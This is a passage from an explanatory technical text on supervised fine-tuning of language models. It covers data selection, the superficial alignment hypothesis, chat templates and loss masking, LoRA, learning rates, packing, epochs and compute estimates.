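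- the length of the whole example
- the length of the reply divided by the length of the prompt
- how rare the words in the reply are
- how close the reply is in meaning to the prompt, according to a small language model

For each measure, they sorted the examples from low to high, cut the list into three parts with equal numbers of tokens, and fine-tuned a separate model on each part. With two base models and two public collections, this took 48 training runs. They scored the models by grades from Claude Sonnet 5 and by perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to replies it hasn't seen.

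The ratio of reply to prompt was the most reliable predictor. Closeness in meaning often seemed to predict well too, but partly because it overlapped with the ratio. In FLAN, a large collection of language tasks rephrased as instructions, the middle third for closeness gave better perplexity than the top third, and about half of the examples with the highest ratios were in that middle third. When the researchers removed the high-ratio examples and sorted the rest again, in a test with one of the base models, the middle third no longer matched the top third. Removing the examples closest in meaning instead hardly changed the results for the ratio.

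Part of this finding follows almost directly from token counts. SFT programs commonly count only the model's errors on the reply, as Meta's did for Llama 2, so the model learns mostly from the reply. In the high-ratio part of FLAN, the median prompt has 44 tokens and the median reply has 24.5. In the rest, the medians are 113.5 and 3. For the same total number of tokens, the high-ratio part therefore gives the model many more reply tokens to learn from. For example, one high-ratio prompt asks for a positive restaurant review, while a low-ratio prompt supplies a long review and the expected reply is the single word "positive".

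InstructGPT's labeler-written examples had long prompts and short replies, so they would have done badly on this measure. LIMA's replies are about nine times as long as its prompts. This may help explain why just 1,000 of them worked so well, though nobody has tested that directly.

The evidence is weaker for the quality of the finished assistant. Necula and colleagues ran each experiment only once, on a tenth of the training data, and the uncertainty ranges around the grades overlap heavily. The clear differences are in perplexity, and it isn't certain how well perplexity reflects quality. The team cites Harada and colleagues' *Massive Supervised Fine-Tuning Experiments* (2025), a large study of SFT, as evidence that perplexity indicates how well SFT has worked. But Zhou and colleagues found that LIMA's replies got better as its perplexity on unseen Stack Exchange answers got worse, so they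 chose the final version of the model by hand.

The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes work by another Liu and colleagues, who found that complexity, such as the depth of reasoning in a reply, often mattered more than variety. That finding is hard to reconcile with LIMA's emphasis on varied prompts. The survey concludes that the best way to select examples depends on the task and the budget. This seems right, so a ranking of examples from one project may not carry over to the next.

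### The superficial alignment hypothesis

LIMA succeeded with 1,000 examples, which can't contain much of what an assistant has to know. To explain this, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining". Under this hypothesis, alignment (the training that turns a base model into an assistant) only teaches the model which of the many formats it already knows to use with people. OpenAI had earlier made a similar remark, that training "unlocks" abilities in GPT-3. If the hypothesis is right, a few examples are enough because the model has little left to learn.

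InstructGPT's success with code and with instructions in other languages fits this idea, since its few non-English examples are unlikely to have taught it French. But InstructGPT went through more training after SFT, so its success is better evidence about post-training as a whole than about SFT.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared the token choices of Llama 2's chat model with those of its base model. They had the chat model answer 1,000 prompts. At each token, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The differences were mostly in stylistic words, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot", and were concentrated near the start of the reply. They found similar patterns in two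 pairs of models where the assistant had been trained with SFT alone.

These percentages can mislead, though. The base model was always given the chat model's own preceding words, so it only had to continue an answer that had already started well. A few tokens can also matter more than all the others. Starting a reply with "I cannot" instead of "Here" can turn an answer into a refusal, and a single wrong digit makes a calculation wrong.

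The same team's second experiment is more convincing. Without changing the base models' parameters, they put a description of a good assistant and three worked examples, 1,011 tokens in all, before every question. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers from 1 to 5. With this prompt, the base version of Mistral 7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for Mistral's own SFT version. The largest Llama 2 base model also scored slightly higher than its chat version, 4.74 to 4.67, but the base Llama 2 7B scored lower than its chat version, 4.33 to 4.47. So a strong enough base model could do very well on this test with no training on replies.

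The same prompt did less well on other tests. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tried it with more base models on MT-Bench, which asks a question and then a follow-up. On the first question, the prompted models came fairly close to their developers' fine-tuned versions, but only two matched them, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. The prompted models did much worse on the follow-up, probably because the prompt contained no example of a longer conversation, the same gap that 30 conversations had filled for LIMA. Lin and colleagues say that training may still be necessary for mathematics, coding and agents.

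The Tülu 3 experiments also show how much the results depend on the base model. After SFT on the same data, Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5 on MATH and Qwen 2.5 7B, a slightly smaller model, scored 49.4. That 18-point difference is more than twice the gain from all the mathematics examples in the collection.

### Where more examples keep helping

The main case against the hypothesis comes from tests with right and wrong answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing numbers of examples, from 100 up to 10,000 where they had that many. They covered mathematics, code, exact instructions and questions that take several steps to answer. (All three did the work at Scale AI, which sells training data and so benefits if more of it helps.)

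Scores kept rising with more examples and roughly followed a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where P is the score, D is the number of examples and b is a constant for each model and task. On such a curve, every doubling of the data multiplies the score by the same factor, so each further increase by that factor takes twice as many new examples as the last.

The team then compared two versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 mathematics problems. On GSM8K the LIMA version got 14.7% right and the mathematics version 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged the overall quality of the same answers, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version less than 1% of the time, evidently because it favored the chatty style and overlooked the wrong answers. It did prefer the mathematics version on the multi-step questions. Still, the result is a reason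 for caution about LIMA's original evaluation, which also relied on preferences.

The researchers also sorted the models' mistakes by type. The improvement in format was nearly complete after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set. This fits the hypothesis's claim that learning format takes very few examples, but counts against its claim that later training adds no ability.

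Defenders of the original hypothesis can reply that even the full GSM8K training set has only about 7,500 problems, a tiny amount of text compared with the pretraining data. It seems unlikely that the model learned arithmetic from them. It may have learned to apply what it already partly knew reliably and step by step. Whether that counts as a new ability depends on the definition, and the original hypothesis doesn't include one.

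Experiments in which one model imitates another leave a similar ambiguity. Lin and colleagues cite work by Gudibande and others (2023), who fine-tuned open models on replies from systems like ChatGPT and found that this may not give the desired results, because factual content depends on a strong base model. People sometimes use such findings against the hypothesis. They actually support its claim that SFT passes on manner more easily than knowledge. What they undermine is the hope that a good manner makes a good assistant. (Pushing new facts into a model through SFT carries a further risk, that it will learn to make things up.)

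### Instruction data before SFT

The hypothesis is also hard to test on recent models because many of them were trained on instructions and replies before SFT began. This may be true of the Qwen models that answered questions without any assistant training, but Alibaba hasn't confirmed it. We know it is true of the Allen Institute's models because the institute publishes its data.

OLMo 2's developers used FLAN in mid-training, the stage between ordinary pretraining and SFT. The FLAN portion, 17 billion tokens according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), made up about a sixth of the smallest mid-training mixture. For their next model, the developers added Tülu 3's SFT data to mid-training. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the 100-billion-token mixture contained 1.1 billion tokens of this data and 5 billion from FLAN, together about 16 million documents. About another 8% of the mixture was worked reasoning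 from other models.

The developers chose even the ordinary web pages in the base model's training data partly for their likeness to an assistant's replies. They trained a small program to score pages for quality, and their examples of good text included UltraChat and WildChat, two collections of chatbot conversations. They then discarded low-scoring pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times.

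They ran mid-training with and without the instruction and reasoning data, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Including the data raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7 and its mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. They removed both kinds of data together, so the test can't separate their effects.

The developers did leave SFT one job, which was to teach the model the usual markers for the start and end of a turn. In a trial that included these markers earlier, the base model began to put them into its answers, and its GSM8K score fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. The developers then removed the markers and separated the turns with blank lines.

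If someone now fine-tunes a base model like this on 1,000 replies and gets a good assistant, the result is weak evidence about what a model learns from ordinary text, because the model has already trained on millions of other replies. Developers benefit, since the base model's maker has already done part of the work. But "1,000 examples are enough" means something different today than it did for LLaMA in 2023.

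### Measuring how much is left to learn

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) try to give the hypothesis a testable definition in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They ask how long a computer program has to be to reach a given score on a task. C(T_δ) is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T. C(T_δ | θ) is the same length when the program may also use a model's parameters, θ, without counting them toward its length. For a task like solving word problems, the first number must be very large, because the program would have to understand English. The second will be small if the model already contains nearly everything the task requires. Their version of the hypothesis is that, for many useful tasks, the first number is large and the second is small.

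Nobody can compute the shortest possible program, so the team built programs and measured their lengths. Some contained a prompt, others a compressed set of examples for fine-tuning, and others changes to the model's parameters. Each program's length is an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. Prompts worked best at the shortest lengths, fine-tuning examples in the middle range and parameter changes at the longest.

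Some of the programs were very short. Without them, the three base models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes brought it to 78.4%. For most of their experiments, the researchers used the models from the end of the first training stage, before the mid-training mixture with its millions of instructions. This removes much of the confound, but not the effect of choosing web pages by their likeness to chat data.

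The same measurements show why critics found that more data helps. Most of the improvement in score took very little information, but the last few points could take a great deal. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the GSM8K score stopped improving only when the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that this answers Raghavendra and colleagues, because the hypothesis, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues define it, does not say that a few examples will bring out a model's best possible score.

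Their answer works, but it makes the hypothesis weaker than the one in *LIMA*, because they set no limit on how long a program can be before the change stops being "superficial". Their results also include a gain that is hard to call superficial. The best they could get from SmolLM3 on GSM8K was 58.4% before its developers' post-training and 82.8% after it. That post-training included GSM8K's own practice problems, which may explain part of the gain. On this evidence, the hypothesis is about right for format and for a good first level of skill, but wrong if it means that further training can't raise the best score a model can reach.

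### When to buy more

A developer deciding whether to pay for more replies should start with the model's mistakes. If it rambles, doesn't follow the requested format or fails to keep track of the conversation after the first question, the problem is how it answers. A few dozen to a few hundred examples of the missing behavior should show whether SFT can fix it. More examples of what the model already does well probably won't help.

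If the answers have the right form but are wrong, the developer can train once on half of the relevant examples and once on all of them, and compare the scores on a test with checkable answers. Suppose the model gets 40% with 5,000 examples and 44% with 10,000. If the power law holds, another doubling should multiply the score by 1.1 again, to about 48%. But that gain of 4.4 points would take 10,000 new examples, where the last 4 points took 5,000, so each new reply adds little more than half as much. The difference also has to be larger than the random variation between runs. When the Tülu 3 team repeated the same SFT run with different random seeds, the average score of the 8-billion-parameter model varied by only 0.3 points, but that of the 70-billion-parameter model varied by 2.6.

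Training a stronger base model on the existing examples may help more than buying a large batch of new replies, so it is worth trying first. It is also cheap to repeat Meta's check, in which people compare a labeler's reply and the model's side by side without knowing which is which. If they no longer prefer the labeler's, more replies from the same labelers on the same kind of prompt aren't worth buying.

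## The training run, step by step

After collecting the replies, developers train the model in nearly the same way everywhere, by having it predict tokens and correcting its parameters. They differ in how large they make each correction, how many times they go through the replies, and how they choose the final version of the model.

### From conversation to tokens

Suppose the collection contains the question "What is the capital of France?" with the reply "It is Paris." The training program combines both into a single text, with special markers that show who is speaking, arranged in a fixed format called the chat template. PyTorch's *A Primer on LLM Post-Training* (2025) describes the template for Meta's Llama 3, in which the text opens with a start marker. Each turn begins with the speaker's role (system, user or assistant) between two header markers, followed by the message and an end-of-turn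 marker. The system turn comes first and contains the developer's general instructions.

After training, the chat software puts the conversation into the same template, ends it with an assistant header, and lets the model write until it produces the end-of-turn marker. According to PyTorch, even a trained assistant will write the user's lines just as readily if the text ends with a user header.

Other model families use different markers. Lambert shows one template derived from ChatML, OpenAI's early attempt at a standard, and two quite different ones from the Zephyr and Tülu models. The choice of template hardly matters, but a model responds badly to a format it wasn't trained on. Open-source tools therefore store the template as a small script next to the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so that training and chat software can use the same copy.

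In this example, the tokenizer turns the reply into five tokens: "It", "is", "Paris", the full stop and the end-of-turn marker.

### Which tokens count

The model reads the whole conversation because the reply depends on the prompt, but the program usually applies a loss mask, which counts prediction errors only on the reply's tokens. The aim is to teach the model to answer the question rather than to write it.

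The end marker is part of the reply, so it has to count toward the loss. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) describes a typical setup, in which the loss covers the response and one end-of-text marker but not the template or the instruction. In the paper's classification tasks, where the reply is a single label, the loss covers about two tokens per example.

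Lambert describes two ways to mask a conversation with several turns. The program can compute the loss on every assistant reply, or only on the last one, with the earlier replies used as context. Training on only the last reply makes sense if the earlier ones are poor, for example because a labeler was asked to repair a conversation that had gone wrong. If all the replies are good, training on all of them gets more out of each conversation.

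### The loss

The program sums up the errors on a reply in one number, the loss:

L = −(1/|y|) Σ log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here x is the prompt, including its markers, and y is the reply, including the end marker. The reply has |y| tokens, y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is all the reply tokens before it. The model assigns probability p(y_t | x, y_<t) to the correct token, given the prompt and the earlier reply tokens. The sum Σ runs over positions 1 to |y|, and log is the natural logarithm.

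A token with a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and the penalty grows quickly as the probability approaches zero. With some made-up probabilities for the Paris reply, the calculation looks like this:

| Reply token | Probability | −log p | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.5 | 0.69 | 16% |
| is | 0.8 | 0.22 | 5% |
| Paris | 0.9 | 0.11 | 2% |
| full stop | 0.4 | 0.92 | 22% |
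| end-of-turn marker | 0.1 | 2.30 | 54% |

The five penalties add up to 4.24, for a mean loss of about 0.85. The model can name the capital of France but hasn't learned to stop there, because in ordinary text another sentence usually follows a full stop. The marker accounts for more than half of the loss, so the next update will raise its probability more than it changes anything else in the reply. If the marker's probability rose to 0.9 and the others stayed the same, the mean loss would fall to 0.41.

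The marker makes up a much smaller share of a 500-token reply. But every reply in the collection ends with one, so the model trains on it thousands of times.

When the program handles several replies at once, the way it averages their penalties affects how much each reply counts. The conventional formula, given in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025), adds up the penalties for all reply tokens in the data and divides by the number of those tokens. A reply of 495 tokens then has 99 times the weight of the one about Paris. If the program averages within each reply first, the two have equal weight. The choice matters when a collection mixes one-word answers with long essays.

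### One update

The program next works out how each parameter affects the loss. For each token of the reply, the model has produced a raw score that determines its probability, and the loss pushes the correct token's score up in proportion to 1 − p. The push is 0.9 for the end marker and only 0.1 for "Paris". The program traces these pushes back through the model, which gives a gradient for every parameter, and then applies the update:

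new value = old value − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. Most programs use a refinement of this rule called Adam, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT. Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's recent gradients and uses them to adjust that parameter's step.

All five predictions come from a single pass through the model. To predict "Paris", the model reads the prompt and the labeler's words "It is". Even if the model would have started with "The", it gets the labeler's "It" as input for the next prediction. This is usually called teacher forcing. It makes training fast because the program can work on every position at the same time. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model first has to write a whole reply token by token.

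The drawback is that the model isn't trained to continue from its own words. In use, each token it generates becomes part of its input, so one odd token can lead to text unlike any reply in the training data. The loss also doesn't account for meaning. "Paris." would be a good answer, but the program compares the model's predictions only with the labeler's wording.

PyTorch compares supervised fine-tuning to learning chess by copying each of Magnus Carlsen's moves. The student can become as good as Carlsen but not better. The limit may be even lower with a team of labelers, because the model copies their careless replies as well as their careful ones.

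### Should the prompt count after all?

Most developers mask the prompt, but some recent experiments give reason to doubt this practice. Chatterjee and colleagues gave the errors on prompt tokens and reply tokens separate weights, each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Standard masking gives prompt tokens a weight of 0 and reply tokens a weight of 1. They trained five base models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on each of three collections, including LIMA. They used 35 combinations of weights for each base model and collection, which produced 525 trained models. They averaged each model's scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, chat and instruction-following.

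Standard masking never gave the best average in any of the 15 pairings of model and collection. Weighting the prompt and reply equally was best in only one. The best results mostly came from a low or moderate weight on the prompt and a moderate or high weight on the reply. On average, the best weights beat standard masking by 6.55%.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares the standard setting with the best of 35. If all 35 were equally good, the standard one would still have about a 65% chance of never coming first in 15 tries. Most of the average gain comes from six of the 15 pairings, which improved by more than 10%, while the other nine improved by less than 5%. The six large gains are harder to attribute to luck, but a developer would need a similar search to find the best weights. In 32 of the 75 individual test results, the best prompt weight was zero.

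*Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) compares training with and without masking on 30,000 model-written examples. The average score was 38.7 with masking and 39.4 without it. When English and French were excluded, the averages were 29.7 and 31.8. This was one pair of runs, so chance may explain differences of this size.

The length of the replies probably matters. Chatterjee and colleagues cite Shi and others, who found that counting the prompt in the loss helped only when prompts were long and replies short, or when there were few examples. InstructGPT's labeler-written examples were of this kind. A prompt weight of about 0.2 is worth trying for such data. For ordinary chat replies, masking the prompt is a reasonable default.

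### Updating all the weights or a small addition

The update rule can apply to every parameter in the model, or the developer can freeze the model and train a small set of extra parameters. The most common way to do the second is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Most of a model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers known as weight matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin ones:

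W + (α/r) × B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. The rank r is a small number such as 64, and α is a fixed scaling factor. W contains about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together contain about 524,000 when r is 64, or 3% as many. Training needs much less memory because Adam keeps running averages only for the parameters that change. The developer can also store many fine-tuned versions in little space, since they all share one base model.

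In the largest recent comparison, LoRA performed nearly as well as full fine-tuning. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned nine Qwen3 and Llama models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from each of four business tasks. In 72 matched pairs of runs, full fine-tuning always had an equal or lower validation loss (the loss on examples held back from training). But LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement over the base model while training only 3.1% to 12.6% as many parameters. Raising LoRA's rank helped up to about 64.

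These were narrow tasks with model-written replies, so the result may not hold for a large collection that teaches many skills at once. The researchers work at Baseten, which trains models for customers. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* describes similar experiments on the Tülu 3 data, with ranks from 1 to 512 and a separate learning-rate search for each condition. Hugging Face's guide to reproducing that work, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, summarizes the finding that a well-configured LoRA can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the compute.

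How well LoRA works depends on how it is configured. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* advises adding it to all the weight matrices. Adding it only to the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, gives worse results even with the same number of trainable parameters. LoRA also needs a much higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. The primer puts the difference at about ten times, and O'Neill and colleagues found a median of about 33 times. People who switch to LoRA without raising the learning rate may wrongly conclude that the method doesn't work.

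LoRA may also lose more accuracy than full fine-tuning when the learning rate is wrong. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared the two on classifying unsafe prompts. LoRA's accuracy was 3.4 points lower at the rate fixed in advance than at the best rate found later, while full fine-tuning's was only 0.2 points lower. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that the original LoRA and nine versions meant to improve on it all peaked at about the same score once each had a suitable rate, though one version needed a rate less than a tenth of the original's.

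LoRA also tends to preserve more of the model's earlier knowledge, a finding that *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* extends. It is the sensible first choice when memory is limited or there are many separate tasks. Full fine-tuning is worth the extra memory when a small improvement matters or the collection is large and varied.

### Learning rate and batch size

If the learning rate is too low, the model still behaves like a base model at the end of the run. If it is too high, training becomes unstable or damages what the model learned in pretraining. Lambert gives a typical SFT rate as 10 to 100 times lower than the pretraining rate. OLMo 2 used 3 × 10^-4 in pretraining and 1 × 10^-5 in SFT. When two rates work equally well on the new task, the lower one is safer. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* reports that a smaller rate greatly reduced the loss of other abilities while sacrificing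 little performance on the target task.

Developers can start their search for a learning rate from published results. O'Neill and colleagues found that the best learning rate for full fine-tuning was near 3 × 10^-5 and fell only slightly, if at all, as models got larger. For LoRA, it was about 10^-3 at every size they tested. Using that value in every LoRA case raised the loss by less than 0.01 compared with tuning each case separately.

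Most runs also lower the learning rate as they go, often along a cosine curve from its peak to a small fraction of it. O'Neill and colleagues compared this schedule with a constant rate, using LoRA on one 8-billion-parameter model. At the best peak rate, the cosine schedule gave a lower loss in all six comparisons. At a rate three times higher, the constant-rate runs failed, with final losses between 1.7 and 5.0 above their lowest. The constant rate did better only when the peak was too low.

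The batch size is the number of examples, or tokens, that the program averages over before each update. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient and lets more processors work at once, but it means fewer updates per pass through the data. SFT batches are usually much smaller than those in pretraining. Lambert reports that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 used 1,024 full rows of 4,096 tokens per batch in pretraining, about 4.2 million tokens, but only 256 prompts in SFT, most of which didn't fill a row.

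Larger batches are supposed to allow a higher learning rate, because averaging over more examples makes each update less noisy. Lambert uses this to explain why Olmo 3's SFT learning rate, 5 to 8 × 10^-5, was several times OLMo 2's. But O'Neill and colleagues found that the best rate hardly changed between batches of 8 and 64 examples, so the rule may matter only for larger differences in batch size. In their experiments, the choice of data set explained 56% to 87% of the variation in final loss, while batch size and learning rate explained at most 7% each. Once the learning rate is roughly right, working on the replies is a better use of the developer's time than tuning these settings further.

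### Packing short examples together

The processors handle a batch as a grid in which every row has the same length. InstructGPT's labeler-written examples averaged 475 tokens. If a row has room for 2,048 tokens and holds one example of that length, meaningless padding fills more than three quarters of the row. Packing puts several examples into each row. Four examples of that length would leave 7% of the row empty.

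Packing takes one setting in the training library that Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes. But the loss mask has to follow each example to its new position, so that the program still ignores every prompt in the packed row, including those after the first. The program should also stop the model from reading one example while it predicts the next, or an answer about Paris may become context for an unrelated question about tax.

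If the program cuts off a conversation that is too long for the space left in a row, the training data may lose the end of the reply, including the marker that teaches the model to stop. Mintlify's *Supervised Finetuning*, a guide to Karpathy's small open-source chatbot nanochat, describes a safer method. The program looks for whole conversations that fit into the remaining space, and when none does, it adds padding and excludes the padding from the loss.

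Packing also increases the number of examples per batch, even though the batch size setting stays the same. Eight rows that used to hold eight examples may now hold 32, which means a quarter as many updates per pass. A developer who turns packing on should recheck the learning rate and batch size.

### How many passes, and which version to keep

An epoch is one full pass through the training data. Two well-documented runs show how much practice has changed since 2022. One is the SFT run for the largest InstructGPT model. The other is the instruction stage of Olmo Hybrid 7B, an Allen Institute research model described in *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026).

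| | InstructGPT 175B | Olmo Hybrid 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | GPT-3 base model | Model already fine-tuned on 2.9 million reasoning examples |
| Training examples | About 12,700 | 2,153,716 |
| Epochs | 16 | 2 |
| Peak learning rate | 5.03 × 10^-6 | 2.5 × 10^-5 |
| Batch size | 8 examples | 1 million tokens |

InstructGPT's small batches resulted in about 25,000 updates. Olmo Hybrid's collection was about 170 times as large as InstructGPT's, but its run took only about 3,400 updates if the total of 3.4 billion tokens covers both epochs, or about 6,800 if it covers one.

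Ouyang and colleagues trained for sixteen epochs, even though the validation loss got worse after the first, the standard sign that a model is memorizing its examples. They tried to limit this with dropout, which switches off a random fifth of certain internal values at each step. With more epochs, labelers' ratings of the outputs and the scores from the reward model both kept improving. The team therefore chose the final version by its reward-model score, which predicted human preferences better than the validation loss did.

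Validation loss and ratings can disagree because the loss depends on the probability of one labeler's exact words, while a rating depends on what the model writes by itself. Suppose that after several epochs the model assigns more probability to its own phrasing, and the probability of a labeler's unusual word falls from 0.1 to 0.001. The loss on that word triples, from 2.3 to 6.9, but the model's own reply may be as good as before or better.

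The result is not a general recommendation to train for 16 epochs. Ouyang and colleagues used the 16-epoch models as the SFT-only versions in their comparisons, but the finished InstructGPT models started from a separate run. For that run, they fine-tuned GPT-3 for only two epochs and mixed in 10% pretraining data, which they found helped the later reinforcement learning. Reward models are also imperfect, and theirs predicted labelers' choices correctly only about 70% of the time. A developer who has collected only written replies won't have a reward model.

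More recent evidence favors fewer passes. In experiments by O'Neill and colleagues, validation loss got worse after about two epochs, the judged quality of outputs did not improve, and models became worse at following general instructions. Adding new examples lowered the loss but didn't make further passes useful. The table of published recipes in *mSFT* lists two epochs for DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.

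Very small collections are an exception because one epoch gives the model few updates. With a batch size of 64, LIMA's 1,000 examples provide only 16. Chatterjee and colleagues trained for five epochs on LIMA, two on a collection of 52,000 examples and one on a collection of 150,000.

The same number of epochs may not suit every dataset in a mixture. *mSFT* trained Qwen3 8B on a mixture of ten question-answering datasets and tested it every quarter of an epoch. Accuracy peaked after 1.25 epochs on AQUA-RAT, which contains algebra problems, and after 2.75 epochs on SciQ, which contains science questions. A single stopping point therefore gives some datasets too much training and others too little.

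Dropping one part of the data changes how the model learns from the rest, so noting each part's best stopping point in one run and then retraining with those stopping points works less well than expected. In the team's tests, dropping a single part moved the best stopping points of the others by an average of 0.91 epochs. Their method therefore looks for the stopping points during training. It trains for a while on all the remaining parts, finds the one that peaked earliest, goes back to the model saved at that peak, drops that part and continues. Across six base models, this raised average accuracy from 61.9 with ordinary SFT to 63.7.

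The gain is modest, and all ten sets have short answers that a program can check. Hand-written chat replies can't be scored as reliably. Still, the finding is a good reason to test mathematics, summaries and refusals separately, since the average can stay steady while one skill improves and another gets worse.

### Checks before, during and after the run

Before training, someone should print a few finished examples, with the tokens that count toward the loss highlighted, and read them. The highlighting should cover the full reply and its end marker but not the padding. This check catches mistakes that cause no error message. In Hugging Face's library, for instance, the setting that counts only assistant turns needs a template that marks where those turns are. Hugging Face adds the marks automatically for well-known model families, but a custom template may lack them.

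The validation examples also have to be separate from the training examples. Ouyang and colleagues divided their data by customer, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both. Examples built from the same few-shot instruction should stay in the same set for the same reason. The developer can then measure the base model's validation loss with the same mask, and the fine-tuned model should at least beat it. O'Neill and colleagues excluded the 38 of their 1,008 runs that failed to do so, all of them LoRA runs at the highest learning rate.

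The model's replies during the run are as informative as the loss. Lambert suggests an exercise that fine-tunes a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on the No Robots collection and prints its replies to the same prompts every 50 updates. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the role markers. After a few hundred updates, it answers briefly and stops. If a model gives good answers but doesn't stop, the end marker is probably missing from the loss or differs from the one the chat software uses. If the validation loss falls and then rises steeply within the first epoch, the learning rate is probably too high.

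The program should save a copy of the model several times per epoch, because the last version may not be the best. Validation loss is a useful first filter for versions from the same run. O'Neill and colleagues found that lower loss went with higher judged quality when the model, data and method stayed the same, but not across model families. InstructGPT shows why the final choice shouldn't be based on validation loss. People should instead compare replies from the two or three best candidates without knowing which version wrote each one. The prompts should include follow-up questions and every kind of task the assistant will handle.

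## Why the run takes hours when pretraining takes months

Karpathy's example, three months of pretraining against three hours of SFT, is a ratio of about 730 to 1. Both stages use the same model and the same rule for updating it, so nearly all of the difference must come from the amount of text. Several developers have published how much compute each stage used. By those figures, the ratio is about right for InstructGPT, more than ten times too low for some later models, and several times too high for recent models that learn from long worked reasoning.

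### Six operations per parameter and token

Nearly all of a model's parameters are weights. For each token that passes through the model, the program multiplies each weight by another number and adds the result to a running total. Making a prediction therefore takes about two arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, per parameter per token.

Learning from the prediction costs twice as much again. The program works backwards from the loss, and at each weight it needs two results. One is how the loss would change if the weight changed, which determines the update. The other is how the loss would change if the number that the weight multiplied had been different, which the program needs in order to continue back to earlier layers. Each result takes another multiplication and addition, so the backward pass costs four operations per parameter and token. Together with the forward pass, this gives a simple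 rule:

training FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Updating the parameters adds little computation, because it happens once per batch rather than once per token. *mSFT* uses this rule, which goes back to a 2020 paper by Kaplan and others, and counts 2 × parameters × tokens when a model only makes predictions.

The split also explains why LoRA needs only about 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning. The original weights don't change, so the program skips the two operations that would work out their updates, which leaves four of the six.

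Since the number of parameters is the same in both stages, it cancels out when we compare them:

pretraining FLOPs ÷ SFT FLOPs ≈ pretraining tokens ÷ SFT tokens

"Tokens" here means everything the model processes, whether or not it counts towards the loss. Masking the prompt saves almost no compute, because the model still has to process the prompt to predict the reply, and training still has to trace errors back through the prompt's positions, which the reply depended on. A second epoch takes as much compute as the first, and a row full of padding takes as much as a row full of text.

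The rule needs an adjustment for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many parts. For these models, Merrill and colleagues count only the active parameters, meaning those that a single token uses. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token.

The rule also leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) at the Indian company Gnani.AI describe Evon v3.3, a model for English and eight Indian languages with 3.3 billion active parameters. The rule predicts about 20 billion operations per token for this model, but they count 22.8 billion for texts of 8,192 tokens and 40.9 billion for texts of 131,072. The rule is therefore close enough for ordinary chat replies but can miss about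 half the work for very long ones.

### GPT-3 and InstructGPT

OpenAI pretrained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10^23 FLOPs. Researchers often use a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is a day of computing at 10^15 operations a second, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. The estimate is 3,646 petaflop/s-days, and Ouyang and colleagues give the actual figure as 3,640.

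"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" puts the SFT run for the 175-billion-parameter model at 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute, about 740 times less than pretraining GPT-3. If a cluster took three months to pretrain GPT-3, it would finish the SFT run in about three hours at the same speed.

The SFT figure is harder to reproduce. The training set had 12,725 examples averaging about 450 tokens each, prompt and reply together, and the run went through them 16 times, for a total of about 92 million tokens. For that many tokens, the rule gives 1.1 petaflop/s-days, less than a quarter of the reported figure.

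Padding probably explains the difference. If the program padded every example to the model's full window of 2,048 tokens, it processed about 417 million tokens, and the rule gives 5.1 petaflop/s-days, within 5% of the reported 4.9. Ouyang and colleagues do not state this; it is an inference from how closely the numbers match. If it is correct, the run used more than three quarters of its computing on padding, and packing several examples into each row would have avoided most of that.

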